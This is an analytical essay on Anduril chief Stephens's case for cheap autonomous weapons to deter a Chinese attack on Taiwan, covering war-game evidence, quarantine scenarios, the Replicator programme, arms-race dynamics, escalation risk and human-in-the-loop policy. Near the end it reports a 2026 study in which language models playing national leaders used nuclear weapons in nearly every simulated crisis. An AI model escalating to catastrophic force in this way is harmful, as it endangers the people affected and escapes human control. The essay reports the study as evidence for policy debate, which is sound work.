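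The United States must also be able to find targets for its weapons. Freymann and Harry Halem argue in *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) that the United States would lose most quickly if its supply or "scouting" broke down, "scouting" meaning the sensors and communications that locate the enemy and pass on the information. If China blinds the satellites and jams the radio links, 7,000 missiles may do little more than 700. Some of Anduril's software is designed for this problem, but the argument for that software is separate from the argument for more and cheaper weapons.

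War games suggest that an invasion would already be likely to fail. CSIS ran one 24 times for a study published in 2023, and in most runs China failed to conquer Taiwan. But the United States lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and its long-range anti-ship missiles ran out about as quickly as Seth Jones had estimated. Jones warned of shortfalls in both missiles and drones in another CSIS brief in May 2026. With more weapons, an American victory would depend less on favourable assumptions and would probably involve far fewer losses. Reducing the expected losses would also help deterrence, because Beijing may doubt that a president would accept losses as heavy as those in the war game.

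### Whether America would fight

Taipei Times (2026) summarises Yun Sun's argument that fear of American intervention has deterred China so far, and that apparent American indifference could persuade Beijing that it has an opening. Stockpiling more missiles would not make America look more willing to intervene.

The earlier model shows how much it matters. Suppose Chinese leaders give an invasion a 30% chance if the United States fights and an 80% chance if it doesn't. If they think the United States is 80% likely to fight, their overall chance of success is

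0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.4

and they hold back. If they come to think it only 40% likely, p rises to 0.6 and they attack, though neither side has gained or lost a single weapon.

The arms backlog is therefore the most important thing Stephens says about Taiwan, because weapons Taiwan already holds will be there whatever an American president decides. If they cut China's chance of success against Taiwan alone from 80% to 60%, p falls to 0.48, just low enough to deter China in the earlier example, even when American intervention is only 40% likely. Sending cheap anti-ship missiles to Taiwan may deter more per dollar than adding them to American stocks.

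Jennifer Kavanagh, of the think tank Defense Priorities, argues that the United States should replace strategic ambiguity with an explicit policy of not intervening in a war over Taiwan. In *A Strategy for Staying Out*, her chapter in the Brookings collection *Cross-Strait Crossroads*, Kavanagh (2026) argues that breaking a Chinese blockade or defeating an attack would be among the hardest campaigns American forces have ever fought, and that core American interests do not require it. She also warns that China could match any rise in American spending, leaving both sides in an arms race that might only make war more likely and more costly.

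Kavanagh's policy would probably do more than Stephens's to prevent a war between the United States and China, because the United States would have promised to stay out. It would do less to prevent a war over Taiwan. Stephens tends to treat these as the same war. The distinction matters little to someone who thinks Taiwan's freedom is worth a serious risk of war, but it makes the case for buying the weapons much weaker for someone who doesn't.

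### Blockade and quarantine

China can also pressure Taiwan without landing soldiers. In a blockade, its navy and air force would stop ships from reaching the island, which is an act of war. In a quarantine, its coast guard would stop and inspect ships under the pretence of enforcing Chinese customs law. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so either could hurt the island quickly.

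In *How China Will Squeeze, Not Seize, Taiwan*, Kavanagh calls invasion "the wrong focal point" and thinks China is more likely to gradually step up its encroachment on Taiwan's air, sea and information space. In The Wire China's *Eyck Freymann on Defending Taiwan* (2026), Freymann says conventional military deterrence is "necessary, but not sufficient". According to the Hoover Institution, his book calls for political, strategic and economic deterrence alongside it.

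Weapons built to sink an invasion fleet are awkward to use against a quarantine. If a Chinese coast guard cutter stopped a gas tanker and ordered it to a Chinese port for inspection, a Barracuda could sink the cutter. But the United States would then have fired the first shot of a war over a customs inspection, so Beijing would expect Washington to hesitate. China would also lose little by trying a quarantine and could easily call it off. If it loses 5 from a quarantine, instead of the 40 it loses from an invasion in the model, then even a one-in-five chance of winning control of Taiwan makes a quarantine worth 15 to China, more than the 10 it gets from leaving things alone.

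Some of Anduril's products could help keep a route open for convoys. Stephens told Arena about the Dive-XL, an uncrewed submarine the size of a school bus that can look for mines and enemy submarines, and the Seabed Sentry, a sea-floor sensor that detects what passes nearby. But Taiwan would also need crews, insurance, much larger fuel stocks and tanker owners willing to send their ships, all of which weapons makers can't supply.

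Defences against invasion are still useful if China prefers to squeeze Taiwan, because Beijing may prefer squeezing because invasion looks so hard. If the defences decayed, invasion would become more attractive. A quarantine would also become more frightening, since Taiwan would know that an invasion could follow if it refused to give in. With strong defences, Taiwan can hold out against a quarantine without expecting an invasion soon after.

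### Trade as a threat

Stephens told Arena that trade is "the only real lever" against China. This is an odd remark given his career, because taken literally it means that Anduril's weapons are not a lever.

The remark makes more sense as a point about punishment. Barracudas in Okinawa might stop an invasion, but they can't make China lift a quarantine. Losing its Western customers might make China do so, and the United States could bring that about with tariffs and sanctions. It could also close the straits that Chinese shipping passes through, as the interviewer suggested, but the US Navy can do that with the ships it has. Cheap missiles would add little there, because most merchant ships have no defences to overwhelm.

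Even so, a threat to trade may not be enough to deter China. ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion (Pt. II)* puts the cost of a blockade of Taiwan at $5 trillion and notes that Chinese leaders still consider a blockade an option. Other countries would bear much of that cost and might press Taiwan to settle.

China can threaten to cut off trade in return. Stephens writes in his essay that it controls 88% of rare earths, the metals that go into the magnets of missiles and drones, and he wants a "total divorce from adversarial supply chains" for advanced weapons. He is right, because a factory in Ohio can't replace missiles during a long blockade if its magnets come from the country imposing the blockade. The United States can keep its own leverage if it limits the divorce to military supplies and Americans go on buying Chinese furniture and phones.

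### The danger of arming slowly

A build-up could provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. The writer N. S. Lyons argues in the newsletter The Upheaval that China can be patient while it believes the United States is in decline. If Beijing came to think America was recovering, it might prefer to attack sooner, as Japan did in 1941. Freymann similarly thinks that Xi, though averse to risk, might accept more of it if he thought he was losing his opportunity.

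In the model, a leader who expects p to rise from 0.6 to 0.7 is better off waiting, because an attack worth 20 today will be worth 30 later. An American build-up would lead that leader to expect p to fall instead, which is a reason to attack sooner. This is a problem for Stephens's timeline, because Arsenal-1 should reach full size only at about the time his window of danger closes.

Freymann and Halem argue that America's lead over China is already shrinking because industry can't produce advanced weapons fast enough, and they want a rapid expansion. If they are right, and the United States holds back to avoid alarming Beijing, it will get a few quiet years and then face a stronger opponent. The sensible course is to arm, but to keep the dangerous period as short as possible and to reassure China in the meantime that the United States is not trying to separate Taiwan from it permanently.

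Cheap weapons can be delivered quickly, an advantage that doesn't depend on the cost exchange. An aircraft carrier takes about a decade to build, so a rival learns of the order years before the ship can protect anyone. The first Barracudas, by contrast, should arrive about a year after the agreement to buy them. China would need months to assemble an invasion force, in full view of satellites, so a year's warning would leave it little time to act before the new weapons arrived.

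## Autonomous weapons and the arms race with China

On 24 March 2026, Stephens told hundreds of executives and policymakers at the Hill and Valley Forum in Washington that the United States is falling behind China in military technology and has only itself to blame. Mike Stone of Reuters reports that Stephens called the contest a "high-tech arsenal of autocracy" race, a twist on Franklin Roosevelt's "arsenal of democracy".

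Stephens accused Congress of failing for a generation on everything from immigration to infrastructure, and said that its rules for new technology are often obsolete by the time they take effect. He exaggerated some of this, for example by saying that more than a trillion dollars of spending on chips and green energy had not produced "a single fully built chips fab". The Taiwanese company TSMC had been making chips at its first Arizona factory since late 2024, with federal support.

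Stephens was equally critical of Silicon Valley. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from military drones, and Google let the contract lapse. Stephens said that engineers resisted such work while parts of their industry helped China become "stronger, richer and more capable", and that "there is no moral neutrality in that decision". He is right that refusing has consequences and therefore needs defending, but that doesn't show that refusing is wrong.

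Stephens had made a different argument in his 2024 interview with WIRED. The journalist Steven Levy asked why Anduril, which had once said it wouldn't build lethal weapons, was now building them. Stephens answered that someone would build them anyway and that Anduril could do it best.

These two arguments weaken each other. If somebody else always builds the weapon, an engineer who refuses does the country little harm, and the Google protest can't have helped China much. Other companies did take over the work on Maven, including Palantir, where Stephens used to work. If refusals did set the United States back, nobody fully replaced the people who refused. Most likely the military got its software anyway, but later and with fewer good engineers.

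Stephens's argument also depends on whom he means by "someone." If he means another American contractor, he is arguing about which company would be more careful. If he means China, he is giving a reason to race that a Chinese weapons engineer can also give.

### The temptation to use cheap weapons

Levy also suggested to Stephens that thousands of cheap weapons might discourage diplomacy and lead to more wars. Stephens cited just-war theory in reply and argued that a clear advantage removes the temptation to use force.

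It does remove the weaker side's temptation, because that side expects to lose, but the stronger side's temptation can grow. Suppose, in the earlier model, that an American president is considering a strike on a weaker country, with p at 0.6, a prize worth 100 and a cost of 55. The strike is worth 5, less than the 10 from doing nothing, so the president holds back. If drones replace pilots and the cost falls to 40, the strike is worth 20 and the president orders it, although the other country has done nothing new.

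The Kabul strike that Stephens admires shows how this can happen. A year after leaving Afghanistan, the United States would almost certainly not have sent soldiers into the capital to kill al-Zawahiri, but it was willing to send a drone. Even if the strike was justified, it happened partly because using a drone put no American soldiers at risk.

Just-war theory does restrain the stronger side, since it allows force only as a last resort and only when the good outweighs the harm. But leaders have to choose to follow those rules, and the fear of losing their own soldiers has often helped persuade them to. Levy's objection is therefore serious for American wars against weak countries, but less so for a war with China, where most of the harm to the United States would remain even with cheap drones.

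### How defensive weapons can feed an arms race

China may also respond to American weapons by building more of its own. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which one state arms to feel safer, its rival feels less safe and arms in turn, and both may end up worse off.

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator programme in August 2023 to counter China with thousands of cheap autonomous systems. According to the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a February 2025 Harvard study, she wanted Chinese leaders to consider the risks of aggression every day and conclude that "today is not the day".

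Washington considers Replicator defensive because its drones are meant to stop an invasion. But Chinese planners see that the drones could also attack ships in Chinese ports. The Pentagon keeps many of the details secret, and the planners can't know what the next American president will do with the drones, so China buys jammers, microwave weapons and more drones of its own. American analysts count these new weapons and conclude that Replicator was too small. Both countries have now spent more without becoming safer.

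The theory doesn't fit Taiwan perfectly. In a pure security dilemma, both sides only want to be safe and could relax if each understood the other's intentions. But China wants Taiwan, and would dislike Replicator even if it fully understood the programme. The important question is how much of China's build-up is a reaction to American weapons. American restraint would gain nothing if China would build the same forces anyway, as Stephens's view of its intentions suggests. But if much of the build-up is a reaction, China's response will remove some of the advantage he wants to buy.

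### What Replicator delivered

The Pentagon set out to field "multiple thousands" of systems by August 2025. It seems to have fielded only hundreds by then, according to The Washington Times (2025), though the exact number is classified. Officials told MeriTalk that they had thousands more on contract.

Responsible Statecraft summarises Wall Street Journal reporting on what went wrong with the programme. Some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity. Some existed only as a concept when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack. These problems partly support Stephens's claim that manufacturing is the bottleneck, but Anduril was also one of the suppliers, with its Altius-600 drone.

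Replicator had an unfortunate effect on deterrence because it gave China two years' notice of thousands of drones but delivered only a few hundred to American commanders. An announcement can set off the security dilemma before the weapons needed to stop a fleet exist.

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group had $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon then requested $54 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he hopes to establish by October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary laws.

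Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth also set up Project Meridian to identify the technologies the military needs to master. Palmer Luckey, a founder of Anduril, is one of its three directors. He will therefore help decide which technologies the Pentagon should pursue, which is the kind of influence Eisenhower warned about.

The Pentagon has begun to deliver drones and counter-drone systems in bulk, but to the Middle East rather than the Pacific. In 2026 it sent its forces there more than 25,000 systems, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). More than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, and only about 1,300 were attack drones. The Pentagon also plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a recent competition, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon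 unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

### Who would win the race?

The Belfer study supports autonomous weapons for Taiwan's defence but says they are unlikely to change the military balance soon. It finds that drones in Ukraine have become less effective since late summer 2024, as both armies improved their jamming and learned to feed drones false GPS signals. China also has jammers, along with anti-aircraft guns and microwave weapons that can destroy small drones. The study also notes that air defences blunted the large drone attacks on Israel and Ukraine.

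Jamming makes autonomy more attractive, because a drone that can find its own target can carry on after the enemy cuts the radio link that other drones need. According to the study, better defences are therefore likely to increase demand for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2025 it estimated that the ones envisaged for Taiwan were at least five years away, which would be 2030 or later and well into Stephens's "window of maximum danger".

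Belfer Center researchers also warn that an arms race in autonomous weapons could favour China, which has more factories, lower costs and a huge commercial drone industry. Stephens's own comparison of how many armed drones each country could make supports this point even more strongly. If it is even roughly right, the United States should not try to outproduce China in cheap drones. It doesn't need to outproduce China to stop an invasion fleet, but that does much less to support the case for the general superiority Stephens wants.

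Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubts that "arms race" is the right term. He argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that an arms race involves unusually fast growth in military spending, while spending on military AI was a tiny part of defence budgets. He saw countries competing to adopt a general technology, more like electricity than battleships, so the country that uses AI best may beat the one that spends most on it.

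Scharre's point about spending was right in 2021 but may soon be out of date. Even $54 billion would be only about 5% of a defence budget of more than $1 trillion, but the growth from the year before would be extraordinary. Congress may not provide the money, though. In October 2026 Hegseth was asking for $50 billion in extra funding for autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026).

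Scharre's main worry was that fear of losing a race would lead armed forces to skimp on testing. There are already signs of this. The Pentagon is preparing to buy far more autonomous weapons, while its 2027 budget request would cut funding for its independent testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Are robots less likely to escalate a war?

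Stephens told WIRED that it is more ethical to fight with robots that are precise and "less likely to lead to escalation". The claim about escalation is plausible because shooting down a drone kills nobody, so the government that lost it is under less pressure to retaliate.

Events in 2019 support him. In June, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in return and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States responded with air strikes and, less than a week later, killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

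Experimental evidence also supports this. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security professionals playing through crises responded with more restraint when a rival shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft.

But a government that has less to lose on each mission may order more of them. Suppose it replaces 10 crewed patrols near a rival's coast with 100 drone patrols, and the rival is as likely to shoot down a drone as a crewed plane. Even if losing a drone is only a fifth as likely to start a fight, the total risk doubles. Drone strikes can also endanger troops by provoking retaliation. After the United States killed Soleimani with a drone, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops.

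Fewer American deaths also will not calm a rival whose own people are dying. If a drone sinks a transport carrying 1,000 Chinese soldiers, Beijing will be under as much pressure to retaliate as if a pilot had sunk it.

Speed is another danger, because two autonomous systems might each treat the other's move as an attack and respond before any person understands what is happening. Trading programs contributed to something similar on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour. The exchanges cancelled the worst trades afterwards, but there would be no way to reverse the sinking of a ship. In a war game that the RAND Corporation ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND's researchers also thought that machines might miss signals that the other side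 wanted to back down. A single game shows that such escalation can happen, but is weak evidence about how often it would.

Newer experiments mostly test AI in command rather than in individual weapons. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had leading language models play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. This is a good reason not to let such models command armed forces, but it is little evidence about a missile whose software only has to recognise a ship.

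Escalation also depends on strategic stability, meaning that rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to keep building up arms in peacetime. Cheap weapons have an advantage here because an attacker gains less from a surprise attack on them. It can destroy 50 fighters on one airfield in a morning, but it would struggle to find 5,000 missiles hidden on trucks. That advantage would shrink if autonomous weapons became so fast that whoever used them first usually won. The Belfer study describes this as possible in the far future, and adds that the weaker side might then threaten to escalate to more destructive weapons.

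The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Stephens's, that losing a robot is less likely to escalate a crisis than losing a pilot. Whether a largely robotic force would make war less likely depends on how much more often governments would use it.

### A human in the loop

Stephens told Levy that American rules keep a human in the loop, and that a person should always be accountable for what a weapon does. He said this applied even to loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. He said a person in a crewed plane decides what uncrewed jets like the Fury do.

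A person can be accountable for a weapon without being in the loop. In the usual sense, a person is in the loop if the weapon can't fire until that person approves the target. For example, a commander can be accountable for a drone that picked its own target two hours after launch.

Stephens is describing a stricter rule than current Pentagon policy, which doesn't require a person to approve every target. Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It allows such weapons if senior officials approve them before development and again before they enter service. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Liang notes has never been clearly defined.

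The rule may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to use their judgement. An expert quoted by Breaking Defense saw more continuity than change in Trump's order. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the order also leaves commanders at every level personally accountable. Stephens's position on accountability therefore looks safer than his position on the loop.

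The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put firmer rules into law. Its draft defence bill would require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. It would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version is vaguer and leaves more to the Pentagon.

A war over Taiwan would be the hardest test of Stephens's position. If China jams the radio links, nobody can approve a drone's target after launch, so the United States would have to keep the drone at home or let it choose its own target. A reasonable middle course is for an officer to pick a particular ship or group of ships before launch and for the weapon to attack nothing else. The directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous. This would work better at sea than in a city, because most merchant ships would have left the area and warships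 are easier to recognise than soldiers among civilians. It would work less well against a fleet that has moved or mixed with fishing boats since the officer chose the target.

Stephens also told WIRED that a company gains little by setting its own ethical limits when an elected government sets them. The AI company Anthropic held to its own limits, refusing contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. Leaving the decision to the government is a respectable democratic position, but it is hard to reconcile with Stephens's complaint at the Hill and Valley Forum that Washington's rules are often obsolete by the time they arrive. If he is right, a weapons maker that relies only on those rules will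 sometimes lack useful guidance.

### Talks with China

The United States and China have begun to discuss limits. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

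Even a written promise would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a technician might turn one into the other by changing a setting. Each side would also fear that its own drones would be useless under jamming if it kept the promise and the other side did not.

Rules about behaviour are easier to verify. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should act near each other, and each crew could see whether the other was complying. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree on how close armed drones may come to each other's ships, and use the new channel to explain accidents. This would reduce the risk of misread signals without requiring either country to give up any weapons.

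Stephens does not discuss limits negotiated with China in his main interviews, his American Affairs essay or the reported parts of his Hill and Valley speech.
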